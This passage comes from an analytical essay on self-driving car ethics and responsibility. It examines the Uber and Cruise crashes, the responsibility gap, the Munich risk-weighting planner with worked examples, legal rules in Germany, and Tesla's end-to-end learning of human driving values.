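Exponent could also rule out the loss of the "pedestrian" label as a cause of the dragging. The software had last identified the woman as a pedestrian 0.3 seconds before the car hit her, but the collision rules treated anything that was not a vehicle as a possible person, so the label made no difference to what the car did next. Such a conclusion is hard to reach with a network like PilotNet, where no separate rule uses the label.

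Pulling over after a collision usually makes sense. A car stopped in traffic endangers its passengers and the drivers behind it, and Cruise's cars had already been criticized in San Francisco for blocking roads and getting in the way of emergency crews. California also expects a driverless car in trouble to reach a "minimal risk condition", which in practice means a stable stop. Koopman (2024) points out in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that the name doesn't guarantee that the risk is minimal. Pulling over lowers the risk for people in traffic but raises it for anyone lying beside or beneath the car. Uber's software waited a second before acting on a danger that might not be real, while Cruise's software acted after a real collision without waiting for the remote staff who were supposed to help it.

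Investigators disagree about whether the car could have avoided hitting her. Exponent calculated that it would have had to start braking 0.78 seconds before impact, just as she landed in its lane, and judged that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too. Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, looks at what the car did earlier. While the woman was still walking across the Cruise car's lane, the car sped up from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph because its learned prediction model predicted she would be gone by the time it arrived. Nearly five seconds before the final impact, the paths the car predicted for her and the Nissan were consistent with a collision, but the software did not respond. The planner checked whether other people's paths would cross the car's own, but not whether they would cross each other's. Koopman's analysis is more useful for engineers, since an attentive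 driver who sees someone stranded in the next lane may well slow down before any collision.

Outsiders can check only part of this because the published review blacks out the tables on collision severity and the car's responses. The public likewise sees Tesla's crash reports only in redacted form. Even with full access, the internal investigators could not determine exactly what Cruise's remote assistants saw that evening (Fortune, 2024).

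### What the designers had not foreseen

Engineers at Cruise explained the dragging within hours. About six hours after the crash, one engineer told colleagues that the car appeared to have moved with the woman trapped underneath, and by noon the next day the team had charted the movement. Yet when the company put this combination of rules on public streets, no one had foreseen what it would do to a person lying against the bumper.

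Each of Uber's rules also depended on another part of the system working well. Discarding old positions is harmless if labels are stable. A delay before braking is tolerable if the operator is watching. Not braking hard when a crash is unavoidable matters little if forecasts come early enough to make such cases rare. About five months before the crash, Uber had also cut the crew in each car from two people to one, because a new tablet made the second person's note-taking easier. On Mill Avenue, the labels were unstable, the forecast came late, and the operator was alone and looking at a phone.

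Both companies could have foreseen this kind of problem. Uber trained its operators to watch for people crossing mid-block, and operators told the NTSB that they met them routinely. The company's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times. Its software still made no allowance for such people, and Uber had no dedicated safety manager to ask what would happen when one appeared. At Cruise, Koopman notes, staff dismissed the idea of tracking a pedestrian through a crash like this one as "unrealistic" and an "insane hypothetical". The chief executive, Kyle Vogt, reportedly called the crash an "edge case". The exact sequence was certainly rare, but people do end up on the ground in front of cars, and a designer can ask what a pull-over rule will do to them without foreseeing the collision with the Nissan.

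Once they had the explanation, the engineers knew which rules to change. The day after the crash, Cruise's engineering and safety teams asked whether to ground the fleet until they had a fix, and Vogt and another executive decided against it. Five weeks later the company recalled the software in 950 cars. Cruise's description of the defect, quoted by the federal road safety agency NHTSA, was that the car might try to pull over when it should have stayed still. A more cautious rule would probably leave more cars standing in traffic after minor bumps.

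### Who answers for a machine that learns

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines would cause harms for which nobody could fairly be held responsible. In his account, people are responsible for an outcome only if they had enough control over it, which includes being able to know how the machine would behave. People have that control over an ordinary machine, so the manufacturer, who specifies what it will do, is responsible for defects and the operator for misuse. A learning machine acts on rules it has formed from experience, which its makers did not write and, if it is a neural network, cannot read. Since neither the makers nor the operator can predict what it will do, neither meets the condition for responsibility. Matthias called this the responsibility gap. He thought society could either give up such machines, which he considered unrealistic, or accept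 that its usual ways of assigning responsibility would fail for them.

Neither crash fits Matthias's argument well. He was chiefly concerned with machines that keep learning while in use, but Uber's Volvos all ran one fixed version of the software, which engineers could have tested as often as they liked against a person crossing mid-block. People had also written the rules that caused most of the harm.

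In Tempe, though, prosecutors charged only the person in the driver's seat. In 2019 an Arizona prosecutor found no basis for charging Uber. The operator, Rafaela Vasquez, was charged with negligent homicide, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. She was partly to blame. Her phone had been streaming a television show throughout the trip, and the NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to respond and prevent the crash. It named her distraction as the probable cause. But it also found that people are very poor at supervising automation that seldom fails, and that Uber had cameras pointed at its operators but rarely looked at the recordings. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for the person nearest to an automated system, who takes the blame when the whole system fails.

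Cruise's penalties were mostly for what the company said after the crash. In briefings the next day, its staff showed regulators a video of the crash, or tried to, in several cases over a faulty connection, and did not mention the dragging. Hours after the engineers knew otherwise, staff were still telling reporters that the car had stopped immediately. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023, partly because of the omission in the briefings, as Cruise acknowledged. The department also found the cars unsafe. Fortune (2024) reported in January that the company had offered $75,000 to settle a state case that could have cost it $1.5 million. It eventually paid the state's utilities regulator $112,500, and later that year it paid NHTSA $1.5 million over incomplete crash reports. It also agreed to a $500,000 criminal fine for a false report,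 under a deal that deferred prosecution. Several executives lost their jobs, but prosecutors charged no individual at Cruise.

People at both companies could have known better. Someone at Uber approved the one-second delay, and someone at Cruise approved a pull-over that did not wait for a human. Neither decision led to a prosecution. In both cases, people who could have been held responsible were not, which differs from Matthias's claim that there is nobody to hold responsible.

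His critics commonly reply that makers can be responsible for an act they didn't predict. A company that knows its software will sometimes mislabel people can be blamed for how the rest of the car responds to the mistake. The NTSB reasoned similarly. It expected errors in an experimental system and faulted Uber for removing the safeguards against them. The critics' reply works well for both crashes, but it is weaker when a company has taken every reasonable precaution and a network still does something no sensible test would have revealed.

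For those cases, lawyers often propose strict liability, under which the manufacturer pays whether or not it was at fault. That would compensate the injured but wouldn't settle whether anyone deserves blame. The philosopher John Danaher has argued that people will keep looking for someone to punish, and may choose a person who doesn't deserve it.

In 2018 Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed closing the gap through design. One of their conditions is that at least one person involved in designing or operating a system understands what it can do and recognises their own moral responsibility for what it does. Uber's arrangement seems to fail that condition. The engineers understood the delay but left the operator to handle the emergency, and the operator, who had the duty to intervene, got no signal that the one-second delay had started.

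Matthias's argument applies most strongly to the learned parts of these cars, whose outputs the published reports do not fully explain. The NTSB lists every change in the label Uber's system gave Herzberg but could not say why the label kept changing. Exponent reports that Cruise's prediction network did not predict that the woman would enter the car's path, but the public version of its review does not show what in the scene led to that forecast. If a single network had controlled the car from camera input to steering, there might have been no "side impact" entry to find.

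## A planner whose ethical weights are written down

Uber's engineers built a trade-off between pedestrians and car occupants into their software, but they may never have assigned numbers to it. A planner from the Technical University of Munich does have such numbers. Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022) set out its formula for dividing risk among road users in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* and published the code. If readable software is enough to make a car's moral choices predictable, engineers should be able to predict this planner's choices easily.

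### From a risk to a trajectory

The planner repeats four steps ten times a second. It generates many candidate trajectories for the next two seconds by combining different sideways positions with different speeds, and calculates the risk each poses to every nearby road user. It then sorts the candidates into four levels, from physically impossible to valid, and keeps only those in the best available level. A valid trajectory avoids a collision and keeps risk below a fixed limit, the maximum acceptable risk. Finally, the planner gives each remaining trajectory a penalty score and follows the one with the lowest score.

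Risk here means the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm it would do:

R = p × H

The probability p comes from a neural network that forecasts where other people will go. *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, 2024), a doctoral dissertation, describes the network, which receives up to two seconds of past positions and an image of the road layout. It outputs a most likely path with a bell-shaped spread of uncertainty around it, and the planner calculates how much of that spread overlaps the space the car would occupy. So even this planner's ethical calculations all depend on a learned part.

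The harm H runs from 0 to 1 and stands for the chance of a serious injury. The team estimated it from US crash records, mainly from how abruptly a collision would change a person's speed:

change in A's speed = (mass of B / combined mass of A and B) × (relative speed of A and B)

If a 1,500 kg car hits a cyclist at a relative speed of 10 metres per second, and the cyclist and bicycle together weigh 90 kg, the cyclist's speed changes by about 9.4 metres per second and the car's by about 0.6. A separate curve for people not protected by a car body raises the cyclist's harm further. The formula leaves out age, sex and damage to property.

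In the crash records, crashes on the driver's side looked worse than the same crashes on the other side, because the driver's seat is occupied more often. The team corrected this bias by treating both sides alike. A bias like that is fairly easy to find in a formula with a handful of coefficients.

A trajectory's total cost combines risk with comfort and progress towards the destination. The risk part, as the dissertation gives it, is

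J = w_B × J_B + w_E × J_E + w_M × J_M − (w_B / n) × J_R

where n is the number of road users and the engineers choose the weights w_B, w_E and w_M. Each term expresses an ethical principle:

- J_B, the Bayes principle, is the average risk across all road users, so lowering it lowers the total risk.
- J_E, the equality principle, is the average difference in risk between any two road users.
- J_M, the maximin principle, is the greatest harm anyone could suffer, however unlikely, raised to a power that brings it into the same range as the other terms.
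- J_R, the responsibility principle, adds up each person's risk multiplied by a number r, which is higher the more that person is to blame for the danger, for instance by running a red light.

Because of the minus sign, a person's responsibility, r, reduces their weight in the average risk, so someone with an r of 0.3 counts for 70 per cent. The team keeps r below 1 so that a rule-breaker's safety always counts for something and the car never gains by endangering them. It has not settled what r should be for any particular offence.

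Geisslinger combines several principles because each gives strange results on its own. Minimising total risk favours a 50 per cent chance of the worst possible harm to one person over a 50 per cent chance of moderate harm to each of two. Equalising risk alone would favour certain injury to two people over a small chance of slight injury to only one of them. A planner that follows only maximin may accept a likely injury to avoid a slightly worse one that will almost certainly not happen.

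### Passing the cyclist, in numbers

An invented example shows how the weights work. A cyclist swerves around a pothole just as a car comes up from behind and a van approaches in the other lane. The car can no longer brake in time, and both ways past the cyclist exceed the maximum acceptable risk, so the planner ignores comfort and progress and compares only the risk costs. Nobody has broken a rule, and every possible injury has a harm of 0.5, so the maximin term is the same for both trajectories and doesn't affect the comparison.

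| | Car's passenger | Cyclist | Van driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow pass: chance of a harmful collision | 0% | 12% | 0% |
| Narrow pass: risk | 0 | 0.060 | 0 |
| Wide pass: chance of a harmful collision | 7% | 2% | 7% |
| Wide pass: risk | 0.035 | 0.010 | 0.035 |

The average risk is 0.020 for the narrow pass and 0.027 for the wide one. The average difference in risk between two people is 0.040 for the narrow pass and 0.017 for the wide one. The narrow pass therefore has less total risk, but the cyclist bears all of it.

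In their first tests, Geisslinger and colleagues gave every principle the same weight, one third. The weighted total is then (0.020 + 0.040) / 3 = 0.020 for the narrow pass and (0.027 + 0.017) / 3 = 0.015 for the wide pass. The car passes wide because that total is lower.

Geisslinger later took the weights from an online survey in which 247 people chose between pairs of risk distributions without knowing which person they would be. The average weights were 0.53 for Bayes, 0.12 for equality and 0.35 for maximin. With these, the narrow pass has the lower weighted total, 0.0154 against 0.0161, so the car passes close to the cyclist. The respondents were mostly German men in their twenties, and their answers varied so widely that Geisslinger calls the average a compromise rather than a consensus.

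If the survey weights stay the same but the network estimates the chance of hitting the van at 6 per cent instead of 7, the cost of the wide pass falls to 0.0140 and the car swings out towards the van after all. The decision changes at about 6.7 per cent, so a slightly different reading of the van's speed could reverse it.

So an engineer who knows the formula and the weights still can't tell which way the car will pass without knowing the network's forecast to within a percentage point. The choice matters to the cyclist even when the planner scores the two options almost equally, because the narrow pass is six times as likely to end in a collision with the bicycle.

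Explaining the choice afterwards is easy if the car has logged the risks. The engineer can redo the sum in minutes and change one number at a time to see which ones determined the choice. PilotNet's engineers could only approximate this kind of counterfactual test by shifting pixels. However, the engineer can't use the formula to explain the forecasts themselves, such as why the network's figure for the van was 7 per cent.

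### Two thousand simulated drives

The team tested the planner on 2,000 scenarios in CommonRoad, a simulator for motion planning. Some scenarios replay recorded traffic, and others are handmade to be dangerous. They compared the planner with a selfish version, which minimises only the risk to its own car, and a standard version, which ignores risk. With equal weights, the ethical version moved risk from pedestrians and cyclists to the car, and their risk fell by more than the car's rose. But in the simulated collisions, people outside the car suffered about as much harm under the ethical version as under the selfish one.

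For the dissertation, Geisslinger reran the scenarios with the survey weights and tried each principle alone. The table adds up the estimated harm from all collisions. The figures for everyone outside the car include vulnerable road users, such as pedestrians and cyclists.

| Version | Own car | Everyone outside it | Vulnerable road users | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes only | 9.32 | 5.58 | 1.58 | 14.90 |
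| Equality only | 14.74 | 5.50 | 0.89 | 20.24 |
| Maximin only | 16.26 | 11.65 | 5.10 | 27.91 |
| Survey weights | 9.48 | 5.73 | 1.50 | 15.21 |
| Selfish | 8.97 | 6.57 | 3.41 | 15.54 |
| No risk term | 12.30 | 16.38 | 7.75 | 28.68 |

The survey weights worked as their designers hoped. Compared with the selfish version, they cut harm to vulnerable road users by more than half and increased harm to the car's own occupants only slightly.

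Maximin is supposed to put the worst-off first, yet vulnerable road users suffered more harm under it than under the selfish version. This is probably because maximin ignores the probability of a collision, so the planner avoids severe but unlikely collisions and accepts more likely ones. An engineer who wanted to protect cyclists might well have increased this weight, and reading the formula would not have shown that doing so could increase the harm to them.

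*Maximum Acceptable Risk as Criterion for Decision-Making* (2023), a companion paper, reports in its abstract that lowering the maximum acceptable risk can reduce risk. In the dissertation's runs with the survey weights, this held only up to a point. Lowering the limit step by step to one in 100,000 cut total harm from 15.21 to 12.00, but lowering it to one in a million raised harm to 12.73. Geisslinger attributes the increase to the simulator, in which other vehicles follow a script and will drive into a car that slows down or stops. This explanation is probably right, since real drivers would usually brake, but it also means the stricter limit's effect on a real road is still unknown.

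The team left the responsibility principle out of these tests because the other road users don't react. The probabilities cover uncertainty about where people will move, but not about whether the car has detected them correctly. In Tempe, unstable labels spoiled the Uber software's forecasts, and a planner with perfect ethical weights would have received the same bad data.

Geisslinger also found that in a single scene, the ethical and selfish versions usually chose trajectories that an observer could hardly tell apart. The differences in harm appeared only over many scenes. In a few scenarios, though, switching from one principle to another would have changed the car's position after two seconds by more than ten metres. A regulator who watched a few dozen drives would probably miss both the differences in harm and these rare large divergences.

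Anyone can look for these side effects, because the code, TUMFTM's *EthicalTrajectoryPlanning*, is public. A single setting switches between ethical, selfish and standard weights, and running all the scenarios takes about 48 hours on ten parallel threads. An engineer can therefore change a weight and learn many of the side effects in about two days, but only in simulation. In February 2023, TUM's *Autonomous driving* (2023) announced road tests with a research vehicle named EDGAR.

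### Choices made in sequence

In the trolley problem, a person makes one choice and knows how it will turn out. Heather Roff (2018), in *The folly of trolleys*, an essay for the Brookings Institution, objects that a self-driving car makes a long series of choices and is never certain of the outcome. Roff expected such cars to use a partially observed Markov decision process, or POMDP.

A Markov decision process describes the world as a set of states. In each state the car can take certain actions, each of which leads to a new state with some probability and earns a reward or incurs a cost. The next state depends only on the present state and the action. "Partially observed" means that the car can't see the true state and has to infer it from its sensors. It therefore keeps a belief, which is a probability for every state the world might be in, and updates it after each observation:

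new belief in a state ∝ (chance of the observation in that state) × (chance of having reached that state)

Suppose the car estimates a 10 per cent chance that a cyclist ahead is about to turn left. The cyclist then glances back. If 60 per cent of cyclists who are about to turn left glance back, and 10 per cent of other cyclists do, the car's belief that this cyclist will turn rises to 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.09), or 40 per cent. A policy specifies what the car should do for every possible belief, for example pass the cyclist if the belief is below 20 per cent and wait if it is above. The best policy has the highest expected total reward, with later rewards counting for less. A car can learn a policy through reinforcement learning.

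Roff concludes that the right course of action will depend heavily on context and may be "unknowable by a human engineer a priori". One reason is that the car's current action depends on everything it has observed so far. Even if each step could bring only two different observations, two seconds at ten steps a second would allow 2²⁰, or about a million, histories. Another reason is that solving a large POMDP exactly takes too much computation, so engineers use approximations, which don't guarantee that the car will choose the best action. Roff adds that something entirely new may confuse a system that has learned from experience.

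The Munich planner makes a new plan every tenth of a second and, unlike a POMDP, doesn't plan for what it might observe later. Its choices still depend on what came before. In one simulation, the car followed a slow scooter on a country road with heavy oncoming traffic. The further the car's speed fell below its target, the more risk it would accept to get past, and it overtook. When acceptable risk was capped at one in ten million, it stayed behind. Nobody had decided that a car should take more risks with a scooter rider after a long wait; that followed from the penalty for lost speed, which isn't one of the ethical terms.

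Roff's argument shows that engineers can't list every choice in advance, but it is weaker support for the claim that they can't foresee the general pattern. An engineer who knows the 20 per cent rule can't predict whether the car will pass a particular cyclist, but can predict that it will hang back from cyclists who seem about to turn. A learned policy over thousands of variables may have no rule that simple.

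Roff also thinks it makes little sense to place moral obligations on the car, but that we can reasonably question the engineers who chose its objectives. The Munich planner does well by that standard because anyone can ask Geisslinger and colleagues why equality should get a weight of 0.12, even if no one can predict exactly how that weight will affect the car's behaviour at the next junction.

### The halting problem

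Englert, Siebert and Ziegler (2014) prove a stronger claim in *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons*. They describe a case in which one choice is clearly right and all the facts are available, and show that no computer program can always find the right choice in such cases.

In their story, an engineer with a criminal past delivers software for a railway switch and hands over the source code. A robot must decide whether to release her or keep her in custody, and it should release her only if the software will never send a train towards the workers on a closed track. To be right every time, the robot would need a method to tell whether any given program ever carries out a certain instruction.

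No such method exists, because it would also solve the halting problem, the question of whether a given program eventually stops or runs forever. Alan Turing's work in 1936 led to the proof that no program can answer this in every case. Suppose a checker could. Someone could then write a program that runs the checker on its own code, then loops forever if the checker predicts that it will stop, and stops if the checker predicts that it will loop. The checker would be wrong about this program whichever answer it gave.

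Englert and colleagues anticipate the objection that a railway switch has to work quickly and can't run forever. They let the engineer promise that her program finishes in time proportional to the length of its input. She can still hide a trap. Given an input of length n, her program runs the first n steps of some other program and misdirects the train if that program stops within them. Every run is short, but some input will trigger the trap if and only if the other program eventually stops, and no general method can determine whether it does.

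The proof is sound, but it has little force against a planner like the Munich one because it needs inputs of unlimited length. A car's planner receives a fixed number of measurements and scores a limited set of trajectories, so in principle someone could run it on every possible input and list the results. The number of inputs makes this impossible in practice, which is a serious obstacle to prediction but not a logical one. Even ALVINN's small picture of 960 numbers, each with 256 levels of brightness, allows about 10²³¹² different inputs.

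The theorem also concerns a single method that would work for all programs, so it doesn't prevent engineers from proving something about a particular program, especially one they wrote to be checkable. Englert and colleagues recommend that manufacturers supply a computer-checkable proof that the software meets its specification, along with tamper-proof logs. They also concede that their hard cases may be rare and contrived. For the Munich planner, engineers could plausibly prove that r never reaches 1. To prove that the planner never unfairly endangers a cyclist, they would need a definition of "unfair" and some guarantee about the forecasts.

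*Why Machines Can't Be Moral* (2024) uses the halting problem differently. It argues that a moral agent must always be able to reach a decision in time, and that no one can be certain that a machine that learned its ethics will do so. A planner that scores a finite list of trajectories and picks the one with the best score always reaches a decision, though not necessarily a good one.

### What German law asks for

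In 2017 an ethics commission set up by the German transport ministry published 20 guidelines for automated driving. Manufacturers should design cars so that dilemmas don't arise, and put people before animals and property. The software must not trade one person's life for another's, sacrifice bystanders, or distinguish between people by age, sex or other personal characteristics. The commission also held that no one can program a true choice between one life and another that is beyond ethical dispute. But it accepted balancing risks against one another, as Geisslinger points out.

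The autonomous driving law of 2021 made some of this binding. A driverless car needs a system that avoids and reduces harm and gives human life the highest priority. If it can't avoid endangering one person or another, it must not weigh them by personal characteristics. The manufacturer has to declare that the car meets the technical requirements (research service of the German parliament, the Bundestag, 2023). An ordinance with the detailed approval rules has applied since July 2022 (reprinted in Verkehrslexikon, 2022). European rules add that the car must not put its occupants ahead of people outside it, and that it should take the vulnerability of different road users into account.

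The Munich team could show that their planner complies with the ban on personal characteristics largely by listing its inputs. The harm formula uses mass, speed, angle, point of impact and whether a person has a vehicle around them. The forecasting network receives positions and a map, so it receives no pictures of anyone's face. A slow walk may hint at old age, but much less clearly than a photograph would. The planner also counts everyone's risk equally in the average, whether they are inside the car or outside.

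The planner fits less well with the commission's ban on setting lives off against each other. Balancing risks and balancing lives are the same calculation at different probabilities. If both collisions become certain and equally severe, the Bayes term favours hitting one person over hitting two, and the formula doesn't mark where acceptable balancing becomes a forbidden trade. The law is easier to satisfy here because it mentions personal characteristics, which don't include the number of people.

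An end-to-end model receives camera images that show whether a pedestrian is a child or a pensioner, but no line in the software shows what the network does with that information. Its manufacturer could edit recorded scenes, replacing a child with an adult, and check whether the trajectory changes. But careful drivers give children more room because children are less predictable, and a network trained on their driving will probably do the same, which is desirable in ordinary traffic. The manufacturer would have to show that this preference disappears when the car must endanger one person or another in an emergency, even though the same network weights control both situations. Tests on thousands of edited scenes could make this credible but not prove it.

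It is also unclear whether an unintended preference legally counts as a weighting. A manufacturer could argue that it programmed no weighting, but a court might find that the car has one anyway. Geisslinger chose a modular design partly because the decisions of end-to-end models are the hardest to explain. A drawback of this design is that the Munich planner has no data on anyone's age, so it gives a child extra room only if the child's movements suggest it.

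### Duties instead of weights

Chris Gerdes, a mechanical engineer at Stanford, thinks no car should do this arithmetic. In an interview for Stanford HAI's *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars* (2023), he argues that no system can know enough about a coming collision to work out who would suffer least, and that a manufacturer whose car took one life to save five would probably face heavy liability. With colleagues at Ford, he derives the car's choices from traffic law and court decisions instead. Drivers owe everyone on the road a duty of care, and may break a traffic rule only if that is necessary to avoid a collision and doesn't violate their duty to someone else.

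If another person causes the danger, for example by riding through a red light, the car must still do everything physically possible to avoid hitting them, but it may not put anyone else at risk. It doesn't compare the likely injuries. In the pothole example, the car would brake as hard as it could and stay out of the van's path, whether the chance of hitting the van was 6 per cent or 7.

This also makes some everyday choices easier to predict. The experts whom Suryana and colleagues interviewed disagreed about crossing a solid double line to pass a cyclist. Under Gerdes's rule, the car may cross to avoid hitting the cyclist but not to save its passenger time.

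The car needs forecasts again once there is traffic. Gerdes would let it cross the line to avoid a bicycle if nothing is coming the other way, but somebody has to decide how far away an oncoming van must be before that is allowed. His rules also call for a safe following distance and a reasonable speed, which engineers have to turn into numbers. These numbers have an advantage over the Munich formula because they set fixed margins. A car that keeps to them behaves the same way across a wide range of forecasts, and its choices change only when a forecast is close to a margin.

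In November 2025, Streetsblog USA's *The False ‘Trolley Problem’ At the Heart of the Autonomous Vehicle Debate* attacked the proposal on behalf of cyclists. In nearly a dozen US states, a cyclist may ride through a red light after slowing down and checking that the way is clear. Elsewhere this is illegal, so on Gerdes's account the cyclist breaches a duty owed to the car. The article goes too far in claiming that this would justify driving into the cyclist, since Gerdes says the car must still do all it can to avoid the collision. But it is odd that the blame for the same manoeuvre should depend on which state the cyclist is in.

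The Munich planner's responsibility term has a milder form of the same weakness, because it removes only part of the weight given to a rule-breaker's safety. Geisslinger and colleagues acknowledge that their software can't distinguish a careless pedestrian from one who runs into the road to escape an attacker.

### Planners since 2025

Later researchers have questioned whose risk a planner should count and whether people should write the weights by hand. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) notes that planners usually define risk as possible harm to the automated car itself. It proposes a planner that can switch between the perspectives of all road users and minimise the risk as each of them would face it. Engineers would have to defend their choice of perspective too, but they could read that choice in the code.

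*Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) argues that cars need more than ethical reactions to rare emergencies, and uses reinforcement learning. It also describes hand-written alternatives, including a planner that ranks road users by priority and reduces the risk to the highest-ranked first. That planner needs no weights, but its choices depend heavily on the ranking. With reinforcement learning, engineers can still include ethical costs in the score used for training, but the car no longer has to add up those costs for each trajectory, so the log may contain no sum for engineers to check after a crash.

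## Tesla: values learned from human driving

Geisslinger and colleagues published their planner's ethical weights. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI team, doubts that engineers can write such values down well. Tesla sells a driver-assistance system called Full Self-Driving (FSD), which steers, brakes and changes lanes while the driver watches the road and remains responsible. The company also runs robotaxis on the same technology, some with nobody at the wheel. FSD once relied on thousands of lines of hand-written rules. Nebot and Berrio Perez describe how version 12 replaced these rules in 2024 with a single end-to-end model trained on recordings from Tesla's customers.

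In *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future*, an October talk to computer vision researchers, Elluswamy (2025) recalled that Tesla had used separate modules because they were easier to debug, but had found human values very hard to put into code. For example, braking too early for an obstacle makes the car slow, braking too late is uncomfortable, and the best point in between varies with speed and situation.

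In a post on X the same week, Elluswamy wrote that self-driving cars are "constantly subject to mini-trolley problems". He added that by training on human data, they "learn values that are aligned with what humans value". Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving* quotes both remarks. He is right that small moral choices, such as how to pass a cyclist, come up all the time. It is much harder to show that a network learns people's values by copying their driving.

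### The puddle and the oncoming lane

Elluswamy's main example is a Tesla on a two-way road with a large puddle in its lane. The car can drive through the water or go around it using the oncoming lane. Entering that lane is usually a bad idea, but here the view is clear for a long way and nobody is coming, so the car goes around.

Elluswamy (2026) explained in a February talk, *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla*, why this is hard to handle with rules. A rule against entering the oncoming lane conflicts with a rule against driving through puddles. Which rule should take priority depends on whether a car is coming and whether the view is clear enough to tell.

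Engineers can avoid conflicting rules by using costs instead, as the Munich planner does. They could give the puddle a cost and compare it with the risk of a head-on crash, but they would have to decide how much risk to a stranger in the other lane a smoother ride is worth. Nobody has a good answer to that, yet most drivers who looked at this road would agree on what to do. Training on their driving means the engineers don't have to choose a number and defend it.

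As with the gap left for a cyclist, the recordings don't show why the drivers steered around the water. They might have been avoiding a hidden pothole, keeping a freshly washed car clean or trying not to soak someone on the pavement. *A Debate About the Soul of Autonomous Driving*, a blog post replying to Elluswamy, suggests that a network might only have linked dark, reflective patches of road with steering, in which case it would also swerve into the oncoming lane to avoid a sheet of black plastic.

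### What Tesla's engineers can inspect

Elluswamy accepts that an end-to-end model can be hard to debug. His own arithmetic, which wallstreetcn's *Tesla's AI Head Reveals for the First Time the Methodology Behind FSD* (2025) reproduces, gives an idea of why. Seven cameras each record 36 frames a second at 5 million pixels a frame. If every patch of 5 by 5 pixels counts as one input, 30 seconds of video comes to

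7 × 36 × 30 × 5,000,000 / 25 ≈ 1.5 billion inputs

Elluswamy estimates that the network receives about two billion inputs in total, including sound, speed and maps. The network reduces them to two numbers, one for steering and one for acceleration. With so many inputs, some will match the driver's braking by coincidence. In a June 2026 talk, Elluswamy gave the example of a car that brakes because tree branches are shaking.

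Tesla's remedy is to have the same network produce other outputs. Engineers can prompt it for the positions of objects, the state of traffic lights or the edges of the road, and can ask it in plain language why it made a decision. Elluswamy added in the post that a small version of the language model was already running in FSD version 14. The network can also build a three-dimensional model of the surroundings in about 220 milliseconds. If the car parks too close to another one, engineers can check this model to see whether the network got the other car's shape wrong. The car doesn't need most of these outputs to drive, and Tesla can attach them in training and detach them on the road.

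The extra outputs should help engineers find errors of perception. If a car runs a red light and the network's traffic-light output was green, the network probably misread the light. If the output was red, the engineers know only that the correct information was somewhere in the network. Elluswamy told the October audience that only the control actions matter in the car and everything else is auxiliary. An auxiliary output can be correct while the steering depends on something else, so it is not yet a faithful explanation. The outputs also don't show how the network makes trade-offs. Engineers could confirm that it had detected both the puddle and the empty lane and still not know how much risk to an oncoming driver would keep the car out of that lane.

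Engineers would learn more from counterfactual tests, and Tesla has a tool that could run them. A second neural network generates video for all the car's cameras in response to the driving network's commands. Engineers can take a recorded scene and make one vehicle cut in while the rest of the traffic behaves as before. They can also replay old mistakes with newer software. In one case, an earlier version of FSD drove too close to a person walking a dog, and the driver took over. In the replay, the newer version gives the pedestrian more room.

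The replay that Elluswamy showed in February was missing a stop sign from the original scene. He said that this wasn't the important detail, which is fair for a test about a pedestrian, but the omission would ruin a test about stop signs. PilotNet's engineers learned that small flaws in a simulator can do a lot of harm.

### From behaviour back to values

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of inferring values from behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the score, or reward, is given, and the task is to find the behaviour that earns the most. The inverse task is to find a reward that explains the observed behaviour. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell showed in 2000 that this problem has far too many solutions. For example, a reward of zero for everything fits any behaviour, because no other behaviour would have earned more. They suggested ways to choose among the solutions, such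 as preferring rewards that make the observed behaviour clearly better than the alternatives, but that preference comes from the researchers, not the data.

Some of the solutions differ in whose safety counts. Here is an invented example. Suppose a driver weighs the cost of driving through a puddle against the cost of using the oncoming lane, which is

cost = a × (risk to people in the car) + b × (risk to whoever is coming)

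Under formula A, both weights are 1, so everyone counts equally. Under formula B, a is 2 and b is 0, so only the people in the car count. In all the recorded drives, the oncoming vehicles are all cars, and a head-on crash is equally dangerous for both sides.

| Scene | Cost of puddle | Risk to own car | Risk to other person | Lane cost, A | Lane cost, B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large puddle, clear view | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | Both use the lane |
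| Large puddle, blind bend | 3 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 8 | Both use the puddle |
| Small puddle, clear view | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | Both use the puddle |
| Not recorded: large puddle, oncoming cyclist | 3 | 0.1 | 6 | 6.1 | 0.2 | A uses the puddle, B the lane |

When both sides face the same risk r, the lane's total weighted risk is (a + b) × r, so engineers can learn only the sum of the weights from the recordings. These three drives put it between 1 and 3. More drives past oncoming cars could narrow that range but would never show how the sum divides between a and b, and the cyclist's safety depends on that division. If the sum is 2, the car will swing out towards the cyclist whenever b is below about 0.47.

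Tesla could reply that its customers encounter cyclists too. Elluswamy estimates that the fleet produces 500 years of driving every day, and software in the cars picks out unusual scenes for training. This data would probably settle the choice between A and B. It would help less with combinations that hardly any driver has encountered, or with emergencies, where a driver's split-second reaction may not reflect considered judgement.

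Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed in 2018 that even a complete record of what a person would do in every situation would not be enough to work out their values, because people make mistakes. A driver who passes a cyclist with 90 centimetres to spare may not care much about cyclists, or may care a great deal and misjudge the width of the car. The same behaviour fits many combinations of goals and ways of pursuing them. For example, someone who pursues a goal perfectly behaves exactly like someone who has the opposite goal and always chooses the worst way to pursue it. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't solve this, because Armstrong and Mindermann proved that some absurd combinations are about as simple as any that fit. Engineers therefore have to add assumptions about when people err, which they can't get from recordings of driving.

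Elluswamy might answer that Tesla doesn't need to work out anyone's reward because the network can copy what people do. In that case, "learning human values" means only that the car drives like people in scenes similar to the recorded ones. In other scenes, its driving may fit formula A or formula B, and nobody at Tesla will have chosen which.

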